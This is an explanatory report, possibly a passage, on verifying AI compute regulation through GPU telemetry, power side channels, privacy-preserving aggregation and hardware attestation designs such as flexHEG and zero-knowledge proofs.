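| How much computing has a run used? | One average per chip, and a list of the chips in the run | Size and efficiency of the run |
| Does the work match a declaration? | One continuous signal, such as supply current, and recordings of all declared work | What the operator declared, and when the work changed |

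### Detecting training from nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether basic readings are enough to detect training. Once a second, they recorded GPU and memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Collecting these doesn't measurably slow the chip.

One study covered 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the data-center B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The study's classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, compared with 62 percent for always answering "training". It also scored over 99 percent on GPU models that were not in its training data, so a regulator might not need examples from every type of chip.

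Those scores come from 30 seconds of readings, but five seconds of readings (45 at nine per second) gave almost the same accuracy.

A single average would not be enough to distinguish training from other workloads. On an H100, 101 of 286 non-training setups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore relies partly on how the readings change over time, including regular cycles in power draw.

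Accuracy falls when the operator disguises training as other work, especially if the classifier's training data did not include that kind of disguise. The tests covered only one server at a time, with at most eight GPUs. About 3 percent of samples without training set off a false alarm, so one round of checks on a 10,000-chip inference service might wrongly flag around 300 chips. A regulator would probably want repeated alarms before acting.

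### Do these readings preserve privacy?

The readings contain no model weights, training data or hyperparameters (the settings engineers choose for a training run), so Rahman and Tajdari call them privacy-preserving. But someone who receives the readings can still infer quite a lot from them.

Memory use gives a rough idea of a model's size. Suppose eight GPUs together train one copy of a model and each uses 70 GB, for a total of 560 GB. Training usually takes four to ten times as much memory as the model itself, so the model would take up 56 to 140 GB, which is 28 to 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. Power and utilization would also show the run schedule and, if training steps lasted several seconds, how long each step took.

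Similar readings can sometimes identify the model. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used seven measures of utilization, memory, temperature and power from V100 GPUs. Given 60 seconds of this data, the best classifier identified the neural network from 26 candidates with 93 percent accuracy.

Each recording contained about nine readings a second, but the classifier used only 28 numbers per recording, which described how much each metric varied and which metrics rose and fell together. Those numbers don't depend on the order of the readings, so sampling once a second would probably preserve much of the information.

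The 93 percent figure may be too high. The 3,430 jobs produced over 17,000 GPU recordings, and recordings of the same job may have ended up in both the training and test data. The classifier also only had to choose from a known list, as in other fingerprinting tests. But the result still shows that basic readings reveal something about the model.

A regulator could collect less telemetry if it already knew that a data center ran only AI. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier first uses the absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed to decide whether the work is AI, then separates training from inference without them. At an AI-only data center, the operator could therefore withhold the absolute memory figure, which reveals the model's size. The pattern of training steps would still be visible, though rounding or added noise might blur it.

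### Measuring from outside the chip

The operator controls the software that collects telemetry, so Rahman and Tajdari's method would need protected counters and signed readings. A probe on the power cable avoids that problem because the verifier owns it, but someone has to install it and guard it against tampering.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models absent from its training data, compared with 55 percent for always guessing the most common class. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip mostly moves data and draws less current. The inference recordings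 covered only prompt processing, not text generation.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to check whether a chip is doing only what its operator declared. The verifier records the chip's supply current during each declared activity (in this test, reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle). A monitor then raises an alarm when the current stops resembling those recordings, so the method needs no examples of training.

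Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was active for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the false-alarm rate on a busy server is uncertain.

The experiment used one GPU and one model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A commercial service might run many models, and the verifier would need recordings of every declared workload. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading as undeclared. With recordings from only one day, the monitor flagged 29 percent of ordinary text generation on other days. An alarm only means that the work is unfamiliar, so the verifier would still have to find out what it was.

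A probe isn't necessarily more private than telemetry, because these probes take readings fast enough to raise the same concern as the magnetic sensor Maia and colleagues used to reconstruct networks. Gargiulo and Kulp took about 10 million readings a second and were still 95 percent accurate at 38,000 a second, but even the lower rate gives five or six readings during a layer that lasts a seventh of a millisecond.

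Discarding the raw recording would protect the customer better than slowing the probe to that rate. Kimpson's method reduces each five-second window, which contains about a million readings, to 25 numbers before the monitor evaluates it. The verifier could keep only those numbers if the operator trusted the verifier's equipment to delete the raw readings.

Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a power meter might fail to rule out on A100s. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format, because energy use per operation varies so widely. With the strictest additional checks, including re-running the declared work, it fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

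Total site power reveals even less by itself. About 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a load of that size doesn't identify a building as an AI data center.

### Calculating the computing used

Counters on the chip can give a better total from very little data. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, gives this formula:

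operations = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × average utilization

Suppose 10,000 H100s train a model for 30 days at 45 percent of their peak speed, which is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

10,000 × 2,592,000 × 989 trillion × 0.45 ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁵ operations

That is just over 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass that level within months.

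The calculation requires only each chip's average utilization over the 30 days, not a trace over time. A chip that runs at 90 percent for 15 days and then sits idle contributes as much as one that runs at 45 percent for all 30. The regulator also needs to know which chips worked on the same run, because two separate runs on 5,000 chips apiece would each use only about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

The right peak speed depends on the number format, and the Commission counts operations in every format equally. A company that reported only utilization would therefore also have to disclose its formats, which it could avoid if the chip reported total operations instead. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure is for sparse multiplication, so using it for ordinary training would overstate the operation count by a factor of two.

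### Why busy cycles overstate useful work

Tensor-core activity is a better measure of utilization than SM activity, but it still includes work that doesn't count toward the legal total. Kimpson and colleagues distinguish the operations the hardware executes from those the model's algorithm requires.

The difference can decide whether a run crosses the threshold. If a company recomputes activations to save memory, training takes about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, but the Commission says the repeated work need not count. If the example run did this throughout, and the 45 percent included the repeated work, only three quarters of its operations would count, and the total would fall to about 8.65 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. Testing the model during the run also keeps the tensor cores busy, and the Commission excludes those operations too.

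A slower clock can cause a different error. Chips reduce their clock speed when they get hot or reach a power limit, so 45 percent of cycles may represent less than 45 percent of the advertised peak.

The EU's Joint Research Centre found that estimates of computation based on hardware and those based on a model's parameters differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It suggests using the hardware estimate as an upper bound, since that estimate normally includes all the computation. An upper bound is enough to clear a run far below the threshold, even if the regulator has to assume the fastest number format. Only companies near the threshold would need to explain how much of the work was repetition or testing.

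The Commission also lets companies estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. A regulator who checked that calculation would learn both numbers, while the hardware method requires neither. The hardware total can still reveal details of the model when combined with other information. If a rival knew that the model had 70 billion parameters, a total of 1.15 × 10²⁵ operations would imply about 27 trillion training tokens.

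### How large is the gap?

A regulator measuring compute needs far less data than detailed telemetry contains. In the example, it needs 10,000 averages for the month. If every chip instead sent 30 readings a second, the regulator would receive about 780 billion numbers. These could help reveal the number formats, the length of each training step and how the company had divided the model among its chips, none of which the regulator needs to calculate the total.

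The gap is narrower for detecting training or checking a declaration, because both require some record of how activity changes, and that record may identify a well-known model. But neither needs the most revealing records, such as kernel names, per-kernel counters or a map of which chips communicate.

A regulator could also take occasional samples instead of monitoring every chip continuously. If a tenth of the chips in a data center were training, 50 five-second checks on random chips at random times would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of missing all the training chips. Those checks would produce 2,250 numbers and probably one or two false alarms.

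## Can rounding, grouping or added noise hide the secrets and keep the compliance signal?

If a regulator needs only coarse readings, a customer can round the telemetry, group it or add noise to it before it leaves the data center. Each method hides some secrets better than others and weakens some compliance checks.

| Method | What it hides best | What it makes harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out fields | Whatever the missing field measured, such as memory use | Any rule that depends on that field |
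| Average over longer periods | The length and internal pattern of training steps | Whether a chip is training |
| Round into bins | Small differences, such as the efficiency of a custom kernel | Whether a run close to a compute limit has passed it |
| Add up many chips | How the customer divided a run among chips | Which chips broke a rule |
| Delay the report | The run schedule, while rivals still care about it | Whether a forbidden run is happening now |
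| Add random noise | Brief events on one chip | Those same brief events |

Leaving out a field hides its information only if the remaining fields don't reveal it. For example, the general tensor reading can reveal the use of an 8-bit format that has no reading of its own. Removing the general reading would hide the format, but it would also leave the regulator without a good measure of utilization for calculating total compute.

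Averaging telemetry over longer periods removes timing detail. Rahman and Tajdari's training detector relies partly on regular cycles in power draw, which an hourly average would flatten, but the same average would still reveal the number format.

Averaging utilization across many chips can hide a violation as well as a secret. Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 chips should be idle but are training at 45 percent utilization. The fleet's average rises by only 2.25 percentage points, which an ordinary change in demand could explain.

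Delaying telemetry doesn't remove any detail, so a parallelism configuration is as easy to infer from six-month-old records as from new ones, although it may be worth less by then. A compute total remains fairly useful after a delay because the regulator adds it up over weeks anyway. Kimpson's power monitor, which typically detected hidden training within three seconds, would lose most of its value.

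### How Google disguised its own records

In November 2011 Google released 29 days of records from a cluster of about 11,000 computers so academics could study how large companies schedule work. *Obfuscatory obscanturism* (2012), by Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein, explains how they prepared the data. They worried less about personal privacy than about commercial secrets: the hardware Google used, the total size of its computing fleet, and performance figures that rivals could adopt as targets. AI companies have much the same concerns.

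Google dealt with the hardest of these by choosing what to release. It picked a single older cluster with no unusual hardware and a varied workload that wasn't dominated by any especially sensitive service, such as advertising. A regulator can't let a company choose its least revealing cluster, but it could choose a random sample itself.

The researchers then disguised the remaining fields. They replaced job and user names with codes, and software version numbers with their rank order. They also rescaled processor and memory figures so that the largest machine had a capacity of 1.0, and rounded the results.

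Rescaling is easy to undo if an observer can recognize a known value in the data. Many programs use exactly one processor core, so a chart of processor use has a bump at one core, and anyone who finds the bump can work out the scale. Rounding to the nearest fifth of a core didn't remove the bump. GPU readings may contain such values too. NVIDIA's memory-activity reading has a practical maximum of about 0.8, so if a rescaled version kept leveling off at 0.5, an observer might guess that 0.5 stood for 0.8.

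Reiss and colleagues also considered stretching some parts of the scale more than others. This fails if the data include totals, because an observer can compare the distorted parts with the distorted sum and gradually reconstruct the true scale. Shifting all the dates has a similar weakness, because an outsider could identify Gmail in the records by matching a burst of failed tasks to a publicized outage. The same method could identify a large chatbot, since its outages are also public.

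The researchers knew that rescaling would probably not protect processor use, and released the data anyway. An outside study, *Analysis and Clustering of Workload in Google Cluster Trace based on Resource Usage* (2015), found that about 93 percent of the machines had a processor capacity of 0.5 and that memory came in four main sizes. Anyone who learned one machine's true memory could calculate the rest. A reply in *CPU usage normalization and analysis*, a thread on the data's discussion forum, points out that dividing a task's usage by its limit cancels the scaling factor, so ratios can be recovered without knowing any machine's true capacity.

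Google disguised the data in a much larger release, from May 2019, in similar ways, as *A Deep Dive into the Google Cluster Workload Traces* (2023) describes. The release covers eight clusters of about 12,000 machines each. According to documentation quoted in Mukherjee's *Help needed to understand Pricing Model in Google Custer Workload traces 2019* (2020), Google divided every memory size by the memory of the largest machine in any cluster, so knowing the true memory size of one machine in the data would reveal the memory sizes in all eight clusters. No published attack appears to recover all the original figures, but a competitor who managed it would have little reason to publish.

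Disguising data can also make it less useful for its intended purpose. Burkhart, Brauckhoff and May (2008), in *On the Utility of Anonymized Flow Traces for Anomaly Detection*, tested several ways of disguising the IP addresses in three weeks of network records. Every method made unusual traffic harder to detect except one that kept addresses from the same network together. That method still shows which machines are grouped together, which could be part of the secret on an AI cluster.

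### Why noise wears off

Suppose a chip adds independent random noise of 10 percent to each reading. If the workload is steady, an observer can average many readings, and the error shrinks with the square root of their number. At one reading a second, an hour gives 3,600 readings:

10% ÷ √3,600 ≈ 0.17%

Averaging a day of readings reduces the error from ten percent noise to about 0.03 percent. Even in a single reading, that noise would barely hide a change of number format, since moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can halve tensor activity.

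Averaging can also remove most of the noise from repeating patterns. If each training step lasts 30 seconds, an hour contains 120 of them. An observer can line up the steps and average the readings taken at the same point in each, which cuts the noise from 10 percent to about 0.9 percent and reveals the pattern of readings within a step.

Each chip could instead apply one secret error for the whole run, so that averaging over time wouldn't remove it. But if the errors were independent, averaging over 10,000 chips would reduce a 10 percent error to 0.1 percent. If all the chips shared the same error, averaging over them wouldn't remove it, but the regulator's compute total would also be wrong by up to 10 percent.

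### Differential privacy and its two very different answers

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one record. A release method meets the standard if, for any two datasets that differ in a single record, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At an epsilon of 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so adding or removing one record makes any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely.

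The usual way to achieve this is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise from a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. Boston University's *Introduction to Differential Privacy* gives the rule for how much noise to add:

noise scale = sensitivity ÷ epsilon

The scale is the average size of the noise, ignoring its sign. Sensitivity is the most that one record can change the true answer. If each chip's utilization lies between 0 and 1, the sensitivity is 1 for a single chip and 1/10,000 for the mean of 10,000 chips. The table applies the rule with an epsilon of 0.1 and a true utilization of 0.45.

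| Figure released | Sensitivity | Noise scale | Where 95% of results fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 10 | −29.5 to 30.4 |
| Mean of 100 chips | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Mean of 10,000 chips | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.447 to 0.453 |

The single-chip figure is useless, and forcing it back into the range from 0 to 1 wouldn't help, because about 95 percent of reports would then be exactly 0 or exactly 1. The noise is harmless for 10,000 chips, where it would change the total of 1.15 × 10²⁵ operations in the earlier 30-day example by less than 1 percent.

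Noise has a bigger impact on small groups, according to slides on *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, published by NIST, the US standards agency. In the middle row, for example, a regulator could check a large company's average precisely but learn almost nothing about a startup's.

Repeated releases weaken the guarantee. Under simple composition, the epsilons add up, so 720 hourly releases over 30 days at 0.1 each come to 72. The limit on how much one chip can change the odds is then a factor of e⁷², about 2 × 10³¹, which is no protection in practice. A tighter formula in an online data-analysis textbook's chapter *Differential Privacy* gives a total of about 22 if one accepts a one-in-a-million allowance for the guarantee to fail, but e²² is still over three billion.

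To keep the month's total epsilon at 0.1, each hourly release would need an epsilon of about 0.00014. That would raise the noise scale for the mean of 10,000 chips to 0.72, which is far too much. A compute total requires only a single monthly average, which would keep the noise scale at 0.001.

Windows repeatedly reports to Microsoft how long people use each app, so Microsoft could average away fresh noise added to each report. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes a system that Microsoft deployed on millions of devices to prevent this. Each device rounds its usage figure and prepares a random one-bit answer for every possible rounded value. It stores those answers and sends the same one whenever the same value comes up.

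The collector can still see when the answer changes, which shows when the person's behavior changed. For an AI company, that could reveal when a training run started or ended. Microsoft blurs the timing by flipping 20 percent of the answers at random. In test data on 3 million users, between 1 and 5 percent had a pattern of changes shared with at most one other person. A company with an unusual training schedule might stand out in the same way.

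A regulator could estimate average utilization across a fleet even if each chip sent only a one-bit answer. By the Microsoft researchers' formula, if 10,000 chips used the deployed epsilon of 1 without the extra flips, the estimate would be within about 0.03 of the true average at least 95 percent of the time.

### The secret is what all the chips share

Differential privacy hides any one chip's contribution to the fleet's data, but a company seldom cares about protecting a single chip. Its number format, model design and parallelism configuration are common to thousands of chips, so the data would reveal them even with any one chip left out. If a fleet's average tensor reading is 0.4 with 16-bit arithmetic and 0.2 with 8-bit, adding noise of 0.001 won't hide which format the company uses.

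Reiss and colleagues had already noted that differential privacy preserves aggregates by design, but many competitive secrets are aggregates. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cloud company that wants to conceal its mix of server types, an aggregate that doesn't appear in any single record.

The guarantee can extend to groups, as Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) explain in *Differential Privacy*, their introduction to the field. Protecting all 10,000 chips together at an epsilon of 0.1 requires 10,000 times as much noise, which raises the noise scale from 0.001 to 10. The fleet's average would then be as useless as the single-chip reading.

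Noise can also be designed to conceal facts about a whole dataset, such as trade secrets. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen, 2022) tested this approach. The noise made an attack less effective and kept the data much more useful than group differential privacy did. But it depends on assumptions about the data that a regulator and a company might not agree on.

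Lin and colleagues hide a fleet's average by dividing the range of possible averages into bins and shifting every reading by the same amount, so that the average lands in the middle of its bin. With bins 0.1 wide and a true average of 0.43, their method would add 0.02 to every reading, and an observer would learn only that the average was between 0.4 and 0.5. In tests on Wikipedia page views and American broadband traffic, this generally hid the chosen statistic better than noise did for the same amount of distortion. But the method protects only one secret at a time, and the researchers offer no guarantee for repeated releases. If the true average drifted across the edge of a bin, the released average would jump, revealing that the true average was almost exactly at that edge.

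Whether a regulator can still check compliance from grouped data depends on where the bin edges fall. For the 30-day run on 10,000 H100s, utilization between 0.4 and 0.5 means between 1.03 × 10²⁵ and 1.28 × 10²⁵ operations, so the regulator knows that the run passed 10²⁵. Utilization between 0.3 and 0.4 means between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.03 × 10²⁵, so the regulator can't tell whether it did. Moving the bin edge to the threshold would fix this. With only two bins, above and below the threshold, the report would amount to a summary attestation.

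### Penrose and hiding in a crowd

Chip designers want to know how customers' programs use their hardware, including programs that customers keep secret. In *Penrose* (2025), McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and NVIDIA propose a way to collect this information that combines several of the methods above.

Each participating GPU profiles one kernel in every 10,000, starting from a random point that changes periodically. Software on the customer's machine counts how many readings fall into each of 128 ranges. It encrypts the counts and sends them to an aggregation server through Tor, which hides the sender's address. The encryption lets the server add up counts from different users without decrypting them. The server sends only the sums to the chip designer, which is the only party with the key.

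Sparse sampling kept the average slowdown to 0.045 percent across 154 test programs on A100s, although it reached 7 percent for some short programs. Sampling one kernel in 1,000 raised the average to 7.55 percent. In a simulation with 100,000 GPUs and up to 2,000 programs, the system covered over 99 percent of the kernels within about a day. In a test on 32 real GPUs, the histograms had an average error of 1.12 percent.

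McDougall and colleagues rejected differential privacy because, in their experiments, the noise spoiled the fine detail that chip designers need. They also argue that differential privacy is unnecessary, because Tor separates users from their data and the readings contain none of the extra information that attackers often use to link records. The argument about lost detail is convincing, but the second argument is weaker, since many attacks on AI workloads identify a model from the readings alone.

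The team measured eight language models. One of them, Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, had an average tensor reading of 0.147, which would suggest a lightly used chip. The histogram showed two separate phases, reading prompts at about 0.60 and writing text at about 0.06, but not their order. Three bursts of prompt reading, lasting 3.7, 0.2 and 0.2 seconds, looked the same as a single burst of 4.1 seconds.

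The prompt-reading peak ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across the eight models, so a model's histogram could help identify it. Pooling all the models removed those differences. McDougall and colleagues treat this as a reason to keep the models separate, because a chip designer wants to see how they differ.

Penrose groups its data by program, which it identifies from the sequence of kernels. For a popular open model, thousands of users contribute to the same histogram. But if only one company runs a secret model, the "sum over all users" is that company's own data under a coded label. A chip designer might guess which company it is if the program runs on a huge number of GPUs.

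The protection also depends on the aggregation server's operator and the chip designer not working together. If the operator gave the designer one user's encrypted histogram, the designer could decrypt it. A foreign customer might not trust them to stay separate if both were American.

A regulator checking a named company has to connect the readings to that company and confirm that none of its chips is missing. This requires almost the opposite design from telemetry for a chip designer, who can learn from a random sample of anonymous volunteers because a few missing or false reports hardly change the result. In a compliance check, anonymity would let a cheater send false figures without being traced, and combining its data with that of many honest users would hide the violation.

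Encrypted addition could still be useful within a single company. An independent server could add up encrypted readings from all 10,000 of the company's chips and give the regulator only the monthly total. That would hide the differences between chips that systems like Alibaba's SkeletonHunter use to infer how a run is divided. Each chip could sign its readings to guard against false figures, which McDougall and colleagues suggest H100s could do. The signatures would identify the chips, but that would expose little about a company the regulator already knows by name. The total would still reveal the company's average efficiency.

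## Can a chip check a rule itself and report only the result?

A regulator that only wants to know whether a training run exceeded a limit doesn't need to see any readings if it can trust whatever adds them up. In a summary attestation, hardware inside the data center adds up the readings and issues a signed conclusion, such as "below 10²⁵ operations", so the readings never leave the building. Some of the technology is already on sale, and some has only been proposed. Most versions require customers to accept a device that can observe more of their work than a telemetry agent can but is supposed to report much less.

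### One check from start to finish

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a design known as flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and can read whatever passes in either direction. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how these processors could together count the operations behind a model trained on thousands of chips. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations per model, the check might run like this:

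1. The rule arrives as firmware. The guarantee processor installs it only if enough of the parties named in advance have signed it, say three out of five.
2. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets its count to zero.
3. While the AI chip works, the guarantee processor counts its operations, using performance counters, the kernels the chip runs, or an estimate from power use.
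4. When a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a list of the sessions that contributed to the data, with a count for each. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own list and keeps the higher count for those it already had.
5. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a guarantee processor adds up the list, compares the total with the limit and signs the result with a private key.
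6. The regulator checks the signature, confirms that the key belongs to a genuine device and sees which version of the rule the device was running. If the certificate includes a fresh random number that the regulator supplied, the operator can't pass off an old certificate as a new one.

The processors keep a separate count for each session to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's figure of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 operations. Even for a million chips, the full list of counts would take up only about 30 megabytes.

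A company could still try to hide its total computation by training a model almost to the limit, exporting it, and loading it, disguised as training data, into a new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying incoming data unless it matches a fingerprint from an auditor who has inspected it. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations and unmatched data had to wait three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten rounds and at least 30 months.

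Protecting privacy can also make the count less accurate. Petrie and Aarne would let an exported model carry its detailed list, so that anyone who later combined two models could avoid counting shared work twice. But that list reveals how many chips took part and how much work each one did. A certificate that gives only "below the limit" hides this, but makes the count less accurate if the model later becomes part of another one. The count also covers every operation the chips execute, including the recomputation and testing that the European Commission excludes from its legal total, so a run just under the legal limit could fail the check.

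### Four designs compared

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside research program would cost $10 million to $100 million, and think it could lead to FlexHEG's deployment in two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing servers. Building the guarantee processor into new AI chips would be more secure, but they estimate that those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions work on a prototype costing under $5,000 a unit that wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements.

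The computing overhead looks modest by comparison. Encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computation equal to about 3 percent of the chip's capacity, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11 percent. If the parties didn't trust the AI chip's own counters, the guarantee processor could also redo a random sample of its calculations. Redoing calculations as fast as one of the 192 SMs on a Blackwell chip performs them would require roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

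Counting operations is an easy case because the list stays short. But to check whether a run used reinforcement learning, for example, the guarantee processors might need a log of everything the chips computed. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs ten kernels a second and that each kernel takes a kilobyte to describe, so 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte to the log every second. Ten kernels a second is probably far too low for language models. A chip that generates 200 tokens a second with a 32-layer model runs 6,400 layers a second, and each layer usually needs several kernels.

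**Workload certificates** would use security features in the AI chip instead of a second processor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* bases them on secure boot, which allows only approved system software to run on the chip. When starting a job, the operator declares whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software compares this declaration with the code and the movement of data, then signs a certificate.

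An operator might delete an unfavorable certificate. To prevent this, each chip could keep a permanent count of the certificates it has issued, or the regulator could add up the chip-hours that the certificates cover. A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if its certificates covered only 6 million, it would have to account for the other 1.2 million.

A limited version of this software is already open source, and Petrie and Aarne say the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on similar records. But the certificates are only as reliable as the chip's security. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related features. Software updates can't fix most hardware flaws, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

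**Weight snapshots** leave most of the checking to a later audit. In a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, which Petrie and Aarne summarize, the chip's memory is copied at random moments, and secure hardware keeps a hash of each copy. A hash is a short fingerprint, perhaps 32 bytes for a model of 140 billion bytes, and reveals practically nothing about the weights. In an audit, the company hands over snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data it says it used to get from one snapshot to the next. The auditor can then re-run parts of the training to check.

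This is relatively simple to build, but an audit exposes nearly everything the company wants to protect. Re-running the training in a small, jointly guarded cluster would reduce that exposure, with the regulator securing the machines and the company watching what leaves the room. Another option is to keep the records sealed, like an aircraft's black box, and open them only after an incident.

A dishonest company might also join records from two different runs into one false history. If the history has 1,000 segments and only the one containing the join is false, re-running 20 random segments would find it 2 percent of the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore favors running tests that need little compute on every segment, including a test for sudden jumps in the weights.

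**Zero-knowledge proofs** rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights of the model. It then produces a proof that a particular calculation with those weights gave a particular result. Anyone can check the proof within seconds, and it doesn't reveal the weights.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system takes nearly 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed a single text of 2,048 tokens. Another takes two to four minutes to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a 30-day training run on the same hardware would take about 82 years. Proofs of inference are improving much faster. The paper also lists a result from the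 vendor Attestable of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the finished model instead of proving how it was trained. The company commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the company proves how well the model did on them. Because the model is fixed before the texts are known, the company can't tailor it to the test. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. But the auditor has to know the model's architecture, which many companies want to keep secret, and the test score doesn't show how much computation the training used.

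A proof also covers only the calculation that the company chooses to prove. To rule out a secret training run on other chips, the regulator would still need a way to account for all of them.

| Design | What a regulator has to trust | Main cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor, its enclosure and the key holders | Years of development and extra hardware | Early prototype work |
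| Workload certificates | The AI chip's own security features | Low, unless flawed chips need replacing | Limited open-source version |
| Weight snapshots | The stored hashes and the tests for false histories | Storage, a guarded cluster and skilled auditors | Simple to build, but few tests of the defenses |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Cryptography, plus a separate account of all the chips | Proofs of training take about 1,000 times as long as the work | Practical for some inference, not for large training runs |

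### What confidential computing hides from the operator

Confidential computing already provides some of what these designs need: isolation, a key built into the chip, and signed records of what software the machine loaded. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have used it to build private AI services.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how a trusted execution environment (TEE) works. In the common version, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and keeps the key in registers that no software can read. The operator's software still manages the machine but can read the data only in encrypted form. As the machine starts up, the hardware records a hash of each piece of software it loads and signs the result, so a customer can check remotely that the right program is running. NVIDIA's H100 has its own key and signed record,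 and it can encrypt its link to the host processor.

The operator can still see which parts of memory the processor uses and when, and can still measure power and network use, so much of the evidence about architecture and parallelism remains available. Confidential computing also does not protect data that the approved program sends elsewhere. If a customer runs an assistant inside the protected area and the assistant calls an outside AI model, the company behind that model receives the prompts.

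Confidential computing turns off the GPU's performance counters, so a monitoring agent on the same machine could not report the activity readings that depend on them, though it could still report the GPU's identity and firmware. At present, a regulator who wanted those readings would have to forbid confidential computing, which would also expose the customer's work to the cloud operator.

A summary attestation could avoid that choice. NVIDIA could leave the counters running for its own protected firmware and release only the conclusion. Alternatively, approved software inside the customer's protected virtual machine could count the kernels it launches, though the regulator would have to require that exact software. An add-on guarantee processor would be harder to use because, as Petrie and Aarne note, confidential computing blocks other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. NVIDIA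 might have to change that too.

### What a yes or no still reveals

One yes or no a day carries at most one bit of information. Nine readings a second add up to 777,600 a day. Neighboring readings are often similar, so together they contain less information than their number suggests, but still far more than one bit.

The limit on bits protects a secret only if the regulator can't keep choosing new questions. Suppose it can ask whether a run used more operations than a threshold it chooses, up to 10²⁶. If it starts at 5 × 10²⁵ and always picks the midpoint of the remaining range, each answer halves that range. After 20 answers, the range is about a million times narrower, at roughly 9.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about three days' work for a single H100.

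If the law fixed 20 thresholds in advance, the 20 answers would show only which of 21 ranges the total fell into, or about 4.4 bits. With a single threshold, the answer would reveal one bit.

Repeated answers to the same yes-or-no question can reveal more than a single answer. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s run at 45 percent of their peak speed. If the chips report every evening whether the total has passed 10²⁵, the answer changes from no to yes on day 27. Anyone who knows the start date and the number of chips can then calculate that average utilization was between 43.3 and 45.0 percent. A single report at the end of the run would reveal only that the total had passed 10²⁵.

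A single bit can also be valuable in itself, since a secret test could check whether a model has a particular width or uses 4-bit numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the approved program could restrict what a regulator's tests do, for example by letting them run a model but not read individual weights. The regulator could also publish its tests, but that would make them easier to cheat.

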